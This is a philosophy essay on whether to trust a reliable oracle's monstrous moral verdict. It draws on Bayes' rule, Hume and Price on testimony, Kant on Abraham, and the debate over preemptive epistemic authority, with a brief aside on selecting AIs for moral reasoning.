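The remaining possibility is to trust the oracle about morality because it has been right about everything else. That record does give some reason to trust it. Many moral mistakes come from mistakes about facts, such as whether an animal feels pain or whether a punishment deters anyone, and an oracle that is never wrong about facts will not make them. It could still make other moral mistakes, since someone may know exactly how much an animal suffers and not think that its suffering matters.

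A hearer who is 99% sure that the oracle's skill with tides extends to morality therefore needs a reason for that figure. She could study whether people with excellent factual records also make excellent moral judgements, but she would need a list of moral questions and their correct answers. If she had a long enough list, she could test the oracle on it directly.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discusses a plan by Carl Shulman that depends on the same step. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the best performer's answers to questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising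 plan of its kind, and thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, discover the right answers to important moral questions. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning in science may mostly consist of fitting simple theories to data, whereas in morality even excellent reasoning may fail if it starts from the wrong intuitions. The plan would select the AI that was best at science, but two AIs could be equally good at science and start from opposite moral intuitions.

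Some observable facts are more closely related to morality than the tides are. McGrath suggests that unrest is evidence that a society is unjust, and that things may go worse for us if we adopt immoral policies. Personal advice could be checked in a similar way. If an adviser tells a man to apologise to his brother, and the family then gets on better than it has for years, the advice was probably good. Seeing this takes some moral judgement, but so little that almost anyone could do it. However, these signs can be misleading. People who do the right thing often suffer for it, as when an employee loses her job for reporting a fraud, and a country may be quiet because its protesters are in prison.

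### Why does moral deference seem odd?

In 2011, McGrath raised a puzzle for moral realists. If there are facts to know about both morality and geography, why should deferring to someone about morality seem odder than deferring about geography? In the interview, she gives the example of a man who thinks that eating meat is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife has told him it is immoral. Nobody would be surprised if he turned left because his wife, who has the better sense of direction, told him to. The conflict between her view and how things seem to him doesn't fully explain the oddness, since McGrath believed physicists when they told her that there is no such thing as "up". It would still seem odd if a student slept through one of Singer's lectures, woke to hear that we owe distant strangers as much as our own families, and wrote it down as something he had learned.

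McGrath came to doubt that moral deference seems odd because morality is a matter of taste. If it were, the oddness would be easy to explain, because the student would be like a diner who hates a dish but decides that he likes it because someone else does. But most people don't think morality is a matter of taste. They argue about abortion as if there were a correct answer, so a theory they have never accepted can't be why deference seems odd to them. Philosophers who deny that there are moral facts also try to explain why moral talk sounds factual. The more they succeed, the less their theory can explain why moral deference seems different from deference about facts.

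Cory Davia and Michele Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue that the puzzle arises for any view on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on who asks it. Korsgaard, who is not a realist in their sense, thinks that moral requirements come from commitments that anyone who acts must have. But if those requirements are the same for everybody, some people should be better than others at working them out, and she has to explain why it seems odd to ask them. The puzzle therefore gives a realist little reason to switch to a view like hers, though a thoroughgoing relativist does avoid it.

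Davia and Palmira's own solution concerns pure moral deference, which they limit to cases where neither person is thinking more clearly than the other. They argue that two such people are *epistemic peers*, meaning they are equally familiar with the evidence and equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. Swapping one's own opinion for a peer's is unreasonable on any subject. Even philosophers who think peers should compromise recommend only splitting the difference or suspending judgement. On this account, the husband is like a mathematician who abandons her own answer because an equally good colleague got a different one.

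This explains less about an oracle than about a married couple. One person might be better than another at telling right from wrong even if both know the same facts and are equally intelligent. Davia and Palmira reply that a critic of realism can't appeal to this possibility, because special evidence about irreducible moral facts would require such facts to exist. That is a fair reply to the critic, but it doesn't show that everyone is a peer. Davia and Palmira also accept that there may be moral experts to whom people could defer without suspicion.

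A simpler explanation may be that moral deference seems odd because there is no independent check on the person deferred to. We would also think it odd to rely on a forecaster whose predictions nobody had ever compared with the weather, and the husband has no independent evidence that his wife is the better moral judge. If this explanation is right, deference should seem less odd where people can see who is good at some part of morality.

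### Recognising a kind person

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, argues that adults can often be justified in deferring to others about morality. Even if all adults were equally capable of working out what morality requires, some would have learned more of it than others. Everyone accepts that children should defer to their elders on moral questions, and the gap in moral learning doesn't disappear when a child becomes an adult.

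In Sreenivasan's main example, a man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man's flat is tiny and he has a baby. He could offer the floor, ask a friend with a larger place to host the cousin, or pay for a hotel, which he can just about afford. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, says that the other friend's couch is perfectly good, and he takes her word for it without seeing why she is right.

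To know that someone like Gina is reliable, the hearer needs evidence that indicates reliability, that a non-expert can use, and that is not controversial. Sreenivasan finds such evidence in the case of kindness. Anyone who understands the word knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street. Some people do such things more reliably than we do, and we can notice who they are. Sreenivasan thinks it is then reasonable to trust them about less obvious questions of kindness, because the same considerations matter in the obvious and less obvious cases. This avoids the credentials problem, since the hearer can judge the easy cases himself and needs help only with the hard ones.

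Moving from easy questions to hard ones still requires an assumption, which Sreenivasan makes for kindness but not for generosity. The man's knowledge that Gina is reliable therefore remains a stipulation. A good record in kindness is also little evidence of how well someone judges justice or settles conflicts between the two. Sreenivasan leaves open whether anyone can identify experts on morality as a whole. The oracle would need that kind of expertise, because saying that a child ought to be killed means giving a verdict on everything that matters in the case.

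People could still start testing the oracle on moral questions they can already answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun or to betray a friend for a small bribe. A source that answered 1,000 varied questions of this sort correctly would deserve some trust on slightly harder ones. But whether to kill an innocent child is one of the easiest moral questions, so if the test included it, the oracle's yes would count as its first mistake.

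## What should one believe when a source that has always been right says something monstrous?

Suppose the hearer sets aside these doubts about testing and grants that the oracle is as reliable about morality as about tides. She still has to weigh its record against her near-certainty that nobody ought to kill the child. The Scottish philosopher David Hume discusses a similar conflict in his 1748 essay on miracles, where he quotes a Roman saying about Cato, a statesman known for his honesty: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato."

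### Hume, Price and the lottery

Hume was writing about reports of events that contradict all experience, such as a dead man coming back to life. When he hears such a report, he asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and he says he will "always reject the greater miracle". On this view, nobody should believe in a miracle on someone's word unless it would be a greater miracle for that person to be wrong.

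Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, replied to Hume in 1767. He had earlier published an essay by his late friend Thomas Bayes on how to reason from observed events back to their causes. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, argues that Price almost surely took up this work to answer Hume, and that Bayes may have done so too. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, reprints Hume's essay and Price's reply, and thinks Price understood evidence much better than Hume did. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, disagrees and calls Earman's attack on Hume "abusive and merciless".

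Price pointed out that we constantly believe reports of very improbable events. Before a lottery, the odds against any particular number are enormous, but we believe an ordinary report of the winning number. If we followed Hume's rule and rejected every report of an event less probable than a reporter's mistake, we could never believe a lottery result. Price also imagined a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets, are true two times in three. If it reported nine such events, we would reject all nine under Hume's rule, though about six would have happened.

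Laplace later showed why the lottery is a special case. An urn holds tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000. Somebody draws one, and a witness who gives a false report one time in ten announces number 79. The chance that 79 came up and the witness reported it truthfully is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. A false report of 79 requires another number to come up and the witness to misreport it, picking 79 from the 999 wrong numbers. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000. The report is nine times as likely to be true as false, so its probability is 9/10, as Price would have said.

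Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces a white ball. The chance of a true report of white is again 9 in 10,000. But if the ball is black, his only possible false report is "white", so the chance of a false report of white is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999 in 10,000. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1,008, which is less than 1%. Drawing the white ball was as probable beforehand as drawing ticket 79, but the witness is much more likely to announce it by mistake.

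Price missed this difference. In one of his examples, a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that somebody has drawn a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Price gave odds of nine to one that the report was true. But in 1,000 such draws, about ten balls would be black. The witness would report nine of them correctly, and would also report 99 of the 990 white balls as black. Only 9 of his 108 reports of a black ball, or one in 12, would be true. The newspaper example is sound because Price starts from how often the paper's reports of uncommon events turn out to be true.

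A yes-or-no question to an oracle is like the urn with one white ball, because if the right answer is no, an oracle that makes a mistake has to say yes. A monstrous answer to an open question would be harder to dismiss. If the hearer asked which of a million possible acts she ought to perform today, an oracle that made a random mistake would be very unlikely to pick killing the child. But mistakes and lies may not be random. Laplace considers a witness who has bet on number 79 and would therefore announce it in one out of every nine false reports. The probability that 79 came up then falls from 9/10 to 9/120, or 7.5%. If the oracle stood to gain from the child's death, its answer would be less credible for the same reason.

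### Bayes' rule for an oracle's answer

Let p be the hearer's credence in the verdict before she asks, and r the oracle's reliability. The chance that the verdict is true and the oracle says yes is pr. The chance that it is false and the oracle says yes is (1 − p)(1 − r). After hearing a yes, her credence in the verdict should be

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

This is Bayes' rule for testimony. It assumes that the oracle is equally reliable whether the right answer is yes or no. It also assumes that the hearer may weigh her own moral reasons against the oracle's word, which some philosophers of authority deny.

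The hearer who began 1% confident that the oracle never errs is now 91% confident, and puts the chance that its next answer is wrong at 1 in 11,000. Suppose she gives the verdict a probability of one in a million before asking. In a million cases like this one, the oracle would say yes about once because the verdict was true, and about 90 times by mistake. About one yes in 91 would be true, so after a yes her credence in the verdict should be about 1.1%.

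The oracle's testimony has raised her credence in the claim about 11,000-fold, but she should still be almost 99% sure that the oracle has just made its first mistake.

The verdict is more likely true than false if pr is greater than (1 − p)(1 − r). Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling pr from both sides leaves

p > 1 − r

In other words, her prior credence must exceed the oracle's chance of error, which is 1 in 11,000. Hume's advice to reject the greater miracle therefore works for yes-or-no questions, though it fails for lotteries. The table shows how much her conclusion depends on that prior credence.

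| Credence in the verdict before asking | Credence in the verdict after a yes | Credence after a yes that the oracle never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 84% |
| 1 in 11,000 | 50% | 46% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The result depends just as much on her opinion of the oracle. If she had begun by giving it an even chance of never erring, the same 1,000 right answers would have reduced its chance of error to about one in a million. Her credence that somebody ought to kill the child, which started at one in a million, would then be about 50%. A hearer who began by giving the oracle a 1% chance of never erring would need about 9,900 right answers to reach the same credence.

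But these answers would have to be about morality, because more right answers about tides would not remove a 1% doubt about whether the oracle's skill extends to moral questions. With that doubt, its chance of error is about 1 in 200, so her credence in the verdict rises only to about 1 in 5,000.

### How far to trust the oracle afterwards

After this single answer, which nobody has checked, the hearer's credence that the oracle never errs falls from 91% to about 1%, as the table shows. An oracle that never errs can say yes only if the verdict is true, so she can't be more confident that it never errs than she is that somebody ought to kill the child.

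She should keep asking it about the tides. With 1,000 right answers and one probable mistake, the chance that its next answer is wrong is only about 1 in 500. That is much worse than 1 in 11,000 but good enough for planning a voyage. She has more reason to be careful with its answers about morality, since the mistake was probably there.

People often trust a source less because it has contradicted them, though this may seem unfair. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to judge claims and the people who made them. One claim was that plenty to drink is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and another version recommended valium instead. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The volunteers gave more weight to claims from reliable speakers, but they also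 changed their opinion of the speaker depending on how expected the claim was. Collins and colleagues discuss two mathematical models in which this is rational. For example, hearing someone say that the earth is flat is a reason to trust them less about other things.

This way of reasoning can polarize people. In simulations based on one of the models, groups of artificial agents typically split into camps with increasingly extreme opposing views. Similarly, if the oracle said that eating meat is wrong, a vegetarian might trust it more and a butcher might trust it less. Both could be following Bayes' rule correctly, but their disagreement about the oracle would only reflect their existing disagreement about meat.

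### If the oracle certainly cannot be wrong

If the hearer is certain that the oracle is infallible, r is 1 and the chance of a false yes is zero. The formula becomes p/p, which is 1 for any p above zero and undefined if p is zero. Even if she had put the chance that somebody ought to kill the child at one in a trillion, she must now be certain of it. Earman notes that testimony can likewise make a miracle certain only if there is no chance that the testimony is false.

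Many people who hear this story still refuse to believe the oracle. Some reject the stipulation because they imagine facing an actual oracle and see that nothing they could learn about it would justify complete certainty. That is a sensible view of actual oracles, but the question was what to believe if that certainty were given.

Others accept that the oracle is infallible but think the verdict could not possibly be true. They therefore think the story describes something that can't happen, like an infallible calculator announcing that two and two make five. To find out which objection someone has, we could ask beforehand whether the oracle might say yes. Someone who doubts its infallibility will say that it might, by mistake, while someone who accepts its infallibility but gives the verdict no chance of being true will say that it never would.

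Assigning the verdict a probability of zero is a strong commitment, because no evidence can then raise that probability. Anyone who would reconsider on learning that the child's death was the only way to stop a plague did not start from zero. They might start from zero on a narrower claim, such as that somebody ought to kill the child even though the death would benefit no one.

### Abraham and the voice

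In the book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him as a burnt offering. Abraham sets out early the next morning. On the third day he reaches the place, builds an altar, ties Isaac on top of the wood and picks up the knife before an angel stops him. In the Koran's version, Abraham sees the sacrifice in a dream and asks his son what he thinks. The son tells him to do as God commands.

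Kant thought Abraham should have refused. In a footnote in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), quoted by Nica (2017) in *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, he wrote the reply Abraham ought to have given: "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Kant has Abraham add that he is not certain the voice is God's, and never could be, even if it rang down from heaven.

Kant's reason is that human senses can't recognise an infinite being. Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct*, illustrate this with two railway tracks, one a thousand miles long and the other endless. Each looks as if it narrows to a point in the distance to somebody standing on it. In the same way, Abraham could not have told God's voice from another very powerful being's, or from a hallucination.

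Like Hume, Kant is comparing two probabilities. Suppose Abraham is 99.9% sure that the voice is God's before he hears the command. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that an impostor would demand his son's death, but only a one in a million chance that God would. The chance of hearing this demand from an impostor is then 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the chance of hearing it from God. After hearing it, Abraham should be about 99% sure that the speaker isn't God. Euripides' Orestes also suspected that the voice he had obeyed was a fiend's, but his sister talked him out of it.

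Kant makes a related argument about an inquisitor in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (translated by Bennett, 2013). The inquisitor is about to condemn a man to death for his beliefs. This is certainly wrong unless God has ordered it, and the inquisitor knows of the order only from documents that people wrote, handed down and interpreted, any of whom may have made a mistake. Kant asks whether the inquisitor is convinced enough of the order to kill a man. Bernard (2015), in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, asks the same question about Abraham.

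The hearer is in a better position than Abraham because she doesn't need to know who or what the oracle is, only that the source of this answer also gave the 1,000 right ones. If she has watched every answer, including this one, come from the same sealed room, an impostor is unlikely and Kant's doubt about the voice is much weaker.

The other half of Kant's argument is that the duty not to kill is certain. Nica objects that if evil can disguise itself as good, good can also look like evil, and an all-powerful God could surely make that happen. Kant's wording leaves some room for this objection, because in *Religion* he describes a father ordered to kill a son who is totally innocent "so far as he knows". The father may be certain that killing an innocent son is wrong but not quite as certain that his son is innocent.

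Abraham also had evidence that the hearer lacks. God had already promised him descendants through Isaac, so if God was always right, Isaac would have to live. Abraham tells his servants that he and the boy will worship on the mountain and then "come back to you". He may have been hiding his plan from them, or he may have expected God to keep the promise. According to Genesis, God was testing him, so the command did not even imply that Isaac ought to die. The oracle's yes can't be a test in this sense, because it answers a question about what ought to happen. (Kierkegaard's later defence of Abraham is about obedience to God rather than evidence.)

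### Other ways to hear a monstrous yes

When the hearer calculated her 1.1%, she considered only that the verdict might be true or that the oracle might have made an ordinary mistake. But an impostor may have answered in the oracle's place. Or the attendant who passed on her question may have said "kid", which the oracle took to mean a young goat, and the answer may have been correct for a goat.

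Misunderstandings are common enough to change the result. Suppose one question in 1,000 gets garbled, and the right answer to half of the garbled questions is yes. The chance of a yes from a misunderstanding is then 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 11,000 for a yes from an error by the oracle and one in a million for a true verdict. After hearing yes, she should be about 85% sure that there was a misunderstanding and 15% sure that the oracle was wrong. The chance that the verdict is true is about 1 in 600. So she should first ask again in different words. If the answer is still yes after several careful attempts, she can largely rule out a misunderstanding, but not an error, since an oracle with a mistaken view about children would repeat it every time.

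If the verdict is true, it may be because of facts she doesn't know. Her one-in-a-million credence included the chance of a plague or some other hidden disaster, and that chance may have made up most of it. Suppose it made up nine-tenths. If the oracle then convinces her that no such facts exist, she should replace her starting credence with one in ten million, and the oracle's yes raises that only to about 0.1%. So the more thoroughly she rules out hidden facts, the less reason she has to believe the verdict. If she came to believe it without ruling them out, she would probably have learned that there was a plague, rather than anything new about morality.

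The last possibility is that no relevant facts are hidden and she is wrong about when it is right to kill. She has given this a probability of one in ten million, and it is fair to ask how she could know it is that unlikely.

### Can anyone be so sure about right and wrong?

An oracle would need about three million right answers, and no wrong ones, before we could use the rule of three to put the upper limit on its error rate at one in a million. Nobody has three million moral convictions or has checked even a thousand against an independent standard. The hearer is therefore demanding a long record from the oracle that she can't produce for her own moral convictions.

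Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, argues that moral reasoning is as fallible as any other kind, though people often behave as if it were infallible. Nguyen recommends accepting our moral judgements tentatively and becoming less sure of them when trustworthy people disagree, even if we have rechecked the arguments and still find our own convincing.

History supports this advice. Kant mentions in *Religion* that "quite able people" said the bondmen of a landed proprietor were not yet ripe for freedom. He replied that nobody can ripen for freedom without first being free. Suppose such a landowner had thought there was only one chance in a million that he ought to free his bondmen, and the oracle told him that he should. He could have done the same calculation as our hearer and concluded that the oracle was almost certainly mistaken. His arithmetic would have been correct, but he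 would have started with an unjustified confidence that he had no duty to free them.

Price discusses a king of Siam who refused to believe a report that water freezes in Europe, because he had never seen ice. The king's experience was uniform, but it all came from one climate. A landowner who has discussed bondage only with other landowners has a similar problem. However many of them agree with him, they have all left out what the bondmen think.

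The hearer should therefore allow for the possibility that her upbringing has misled her. Even a small allowance makes a great difference. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her moral judgement on this question is no more reliable than a coin toss. That raises her starting credence in the verdict to about 1 in 2,000, and her credence after the oracle says yes should be 85%. If she also has the 1% doubt about whether the oracle's skill extends to morality, it should be only 9%. She doesn't know her own reliability or the oracle's precisely enough to tell which of these figures to trust.

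Even philosophers who object to adopting moral views on somebody else's word can accept that the oracle's answer should make a listener less confident in her own judgement. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the idea that moral testimony can be a reason to doubt an existing judgement, even if it can't be a reason to form a new one. They compare this to a diner who quickly works out that his share of the bill is £17.88, then learns that the nine others at the table all make it £17.99, and so ought to be less sure of his answer. They tentatively suggest, however, that moral testimony may not give reason for doubt in quite the same circumstances as testimony about bills.

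One reply is that some convictions are more certain than any argument against them. G. E. Moore answered Hume's scepticism about the external world this way. Moore argued that if Hume's principles were true, he could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Since he did know this, he concluded that the principles were false. Likewise, the hearer could say that she is more certain that nobody ought to kill the child than she is of any estimate of the oracle's reliability.

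The landowner could say the same about his bondmen, so the reply needs some way of telling the two convictions apart. He profits from his, while she gains nothing if the child lives. His also rests on a claim about what bondmen would do with their freedom, which he could have tested by freeing some. And opponents of bondage could appeal to convictions he already held about cruelty and theft, and ask why he made an exception for his estate. Still, these differences don't show that her conviction is beyond doubt. Many parents in ancient Greece left unwanted babies outdoors to die, and presumably some saw nothing wrong with it.

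A better defence starts with how she could know that the oracle is right about morality. A record on tides doesn't show that, and a record on moral questions is only as reliable as the convictions somebody used to mark the answers, such as that it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. Her conviction about the child is at least as firm as those. If she doubts her moral judgement enough to give up that conviction, she must also doubt the marking, so the oracle's moral record gives her much less reason to believe the verdict.

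The landowner can't defend himself this way. An examiner could mark the oracle's answers about torture, theft and broken promises without assuming that bondmen are unfit for freedom. If the oracle got all of those right and then told the landowner to free his bondmen, he could doubt his view of bondage without doubting the marks, and he would have a strong reason to change his mind.

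## Should an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them?

The hearer reached her 1.1% by weighing her near-certainty that nobody ought to kill the child against the oracle's record. Some philosophers object that once she recognises the oracle as an authority on a question, its verdict replaces her own reasons on that question, a view called *preemption*. She would then have to consider only that a source with a 1 in 11,000 chance of error has said yes, so she should be about 99.99% sure that somebody ought to kill the child. Opponents of preemption favour *weighing*, which means adding the verdict to her other evidence.

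Preemption, the idea that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons, comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to explain what it means to accept someone's commands as binding, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). The replaced reasons don't disappear. Lackey explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He still knows that he is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but he doesn't weigh these facts to decide whether to stop.

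Zagzebski recommends treating only authorities this way. A person should accept someone as an authority if she judges, after thinking as carefully and honestly as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

### The track-record argument

Raz imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares. He has advice from a financial expert, and all he knows about her is that she makes fewer mistakes than he does. He could make up his own mind first and then give her opinion some extra weight. He would then make mistakes at her rate when he followed her and at his own higher rate when he overruled her. Raz concludes that he can match her performance only by following her every time.

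Suppose the expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the client about 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions they will disagree on 340, and the expert will be right on 270 of those. A client who always defers gets 900 right. If he overrules the expert in a random half of their disagreements, he gets only 800 right. Raz understates the loss. In the 170 cases where the client overrules the expert, he is wrong 135 times, or 79% of the time, compared with his usual 30%, because disagreeing with a better judge is a sign that he has made a mistake.

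Zagzebski also cites experiments comparing rats with people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green in about 75% of their predictions. Their green predictions are right 75% of the time and their red ones 25%, so overall they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should always follow the expert's advice.

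The rats do better, but this has little to do with preemption. Anyone who weighed the evidence properly would see before each flash that green was three times as likely as red, and would predict green every time. Lackey similarly argues that a person could follow an expert on every question because the expert's word always outweighed her own reasons, without setting those reasons aside.

Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, points out in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) that we can't just give an expert whatever weight would make their view prevail, because the weight should reflect how much more trustworthy the expert is. He imagines a layperson who is 90% sure that a claim is false. An expert she considers twice as trustworthy as herself is 55% sure that it is true. If she averages their credences and counts the expert's twice, she ends up 40% sure that it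 is true. She still thinks the claim is probably false, although the expert thinks it is probably true.

Whether that is a mistake depends on why she was 90% sure. 0.4 may be sensible if she has seen something the expert hasn't, but if the expert has already considered everything she knows, she is counting her evidence twice.

The track-record argument also leaves out an option. The owner of the shares must either sell or keep them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement, as Keren observes in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014). If the client held an opinion only when he and the expert agreed, he would have opinions on 660 of the 1,000 questions and be wrong on 30 of them, an error rate of 4.5% compared with the expert's 10%. But he would have no opinion on the other 340, most of which the expert got right. With an infallible oracle,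 suspending judgement would never save him from an error and would only leave him with fewer true beliefs.

Keren still thinks that people should often let an authority's belief preempt their own, provided they are justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for it. It isn't enough that the authority is a better judge than they are. In Keren's example, ignorant Al knows that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely than he is to be wrong about something, but she is still very likely to be wrong, so he isn't justified in believing what she says.

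### The pastor and the pills

Preemption is most attractive when people have reason to distrust their own judgement. Lackey rejects preemption but gives a good example of its appeal. Someone knows that he is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is excellent at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, his sexism may affect the weighing. The landowner who asked the oracle about his bondmen had the same problem and would have done better to let its answer replace his reasons.

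In Lackey's main counterexample, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on moral matters, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence that this is false, but if his word replaces all of it, she ought to believe him.

Zagzebski answers that an outrageous statement can make us stop regarding someone as an authority. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. The patient is surer that this is too many than that the doctor is a good guide to her health, so she can withdraw her trust. Lackey objects that comparing the two beliefs this way is just weighing. She also asks how the pastor's statement could seem outrageous, since it is wildly implausible only in light of what the churchgoer already knows about men and women, which the churchgoer has supposedly set aside. And if everyone around the churchgoer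 learned morality from the same pastor, the statement may not seem outrageous to any of them.

Grundmann defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), but he agrees that Zagzebski can't let people reject an authority for reasons it has displaced, because reasons that have been set aside have no weight. He has a good answer, though, to Lackey's question about how a verdict can seem outrageous. People who know that they are looking at an optical illusion still see it. Similarly, if a rope that fits tightly round the equator were 12 metres longer, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. This is easy to prove, but it seems absurd to most people. The hearer's horror at the oracle's answer might also be a strong impression that she is no longer entitled to rely on.

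### Deferring except when certain

Lackey suggests a policy that she thinks would beat constant deference, which is to follow an authority except when one is certain that the authority is wrong. On yes-or-no questions it is easy to work out when this helps. Whenever the hearer overrules the authority, one of them is right and the other is wrong. If she is right, the exception turns a mistake into a correct answer. If she is wrong, it does the reverse. Suppose she makes k exceptions and is right in a fraction q of them. She gains qk correct answers and loses (1 − q)k, so her net gain is

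k(2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is more than 1/2. If the authority is infallible, q is zero and every exception is a mistake.

Because q is how often people are right when they feel certain and the authority disagrees, it may be much lower than how often they are right whenever they feel certain. People who are nearly always right when they feel certain may therefore think they easily meet this standard when they don't. Suppose the hearer is right 99% of the time when she is certain, and her mistakes are independent of the authority's. If the authority is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 questions on which she is certain, they will disagree on 108 and she will be right on 99 of those, so her exceptions help a great deal. But a policy that works well with pastors could be disastrous with the oracle, which errs only once in 11,000 answers. Out of 11,000 questions on which she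 is certain, she will be wrong on 110 and the oracle on one, so her exceptions would prevent about one mistake and cause about 110.

Her certainty about the child may be much more reliable than 99%. If only one in a million of her convictions this firm is false, she will be right in about 99% of the exceptions she makes to the oracle's answers. The same calculation gave her 1.1%, the complement of this figure. Lackey's policy and Bayes' rule therefore both depend on how reliable people are when they feel certain.

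Grundmann doubts that they are reliable enough. He cites the psychologist David Dunning, who found that incompetent people are often unaware of their incompetence. People feel sure of an answer when they can give reasons for it, when it comes to them easily, and when it fits what they already believe, but a wrong answer can meet all these conditions. Grundmann's example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Studies have found that about 85% of people refuse to switch, though switching would double their chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3.

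But anyone who doubts the experts about the Monty Hall puzzle can play the game a few hundred times and count how often switching wins. Grundmann admits that whether Lackey's exceptions would make people right more often is an empirical question, but nobody can check moral certainty with a test like that.

Lackey also suggests making exceptions only when one *knows* that the authority is wrong. Such exceptions would always be correct, because nobody can know something false. But Hexsel argues in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople can rarely know this, partly because an expert's disagreement undermines most claims to know better.

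### Has the expert already considered it?

Grundmann's main argument for preemption is about evidence rather than track records. Suppose Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, takes a few seconds to say that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. A slower person's own calculation is no use to her, because she will either get the same answer, which Grundmann says makes no difference, or a different one, which is very probably wrong.

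He thinks that laypeople are usually in the same position with experts. An expert has probably considered all the relevant evidence that a layperson has, and is better at judging it. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she will move at least slightly away from the expert's view. But she has reason to think that the expert's view is the rational one, and therefore that any departure from it is irrational.

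Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Jäger (2022), in the survey *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński about learning to fly. Bocheński had carefully calculated that he should make a certain flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, said that this was nonsense, that 5,500 feet was enough, and that he should take another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor climbed into his own plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Someone who gets only a yes from an oracle likewise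 doesn't know whether the answer takes their reasons into account.

If she gets the same answer as Bryan, she should also be more confident in it than before, because Bryan occasionally makes mistakes and two people working separately are unlikely to make the same one. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy that an authority's word together with an independent reason of one's own supports a claim better than the authority's word alone.

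Grundmann compares the layperson's reasons to the look of objects under a red lamp. Fred sees some widgets that look red and believes that they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. Philosophers call the colleague's remark a *defeater*, a reason that removes the support for a belief. It shows that the widgets' looking red is no evidence that they are red, though it doesn't suggest that they are some other colour. Looking again wouldn't help Fred answer his colleague, however vivid the red. He would need other evidence, such as another person's word that the colleague had lied. Grundmann says that an expert's verdict likewise makes the layperson's own reasons unusable, however strong they were. His later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026), defends preemption against ten common objections and explains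 expert testimony as evidence that laypeople should not rely on their own reasoning.

But the hearer's horror at killing the child is some evidence that the oracle has made a mistake, whereas the redness of the widgets is no evidence that Fred's colleague has. If a red light is shining, the widgets will look red whatever colour they are, so Fred sees exactly what his colleague's remark would lead him to expect. If the killing were right, as the oracle says, and the hearer were even a fairly good judge of such things, it would be surprising that she found it so horrible.

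### What could still count against a moral oracle?

In Grundmann's version of preemption, an expert's verdict replaces only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. A patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's statement that she has no pain, because she can feel it and the doctor can't. People who know nothing about meteorology can reject a forecast of a shower of potatoes on grounds of physics. Anyone can reject a biological theory that contradicts itself. People can also reject one expert's claim because most other experts deny it, and Grundmann thinks most churchgoers could resist the pastor this way.

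He accepts that this doesn't protect everybody. If the pastor's community has no contact with other moral experts, its members ought to believe him, since a belief can be rational and still false. Jäger suggests that someone like the pastor may not be an authority, if an authority must actually be a better judge. But this doesn't help the churchgoers, who can't tell that he is no better a judge than they are.

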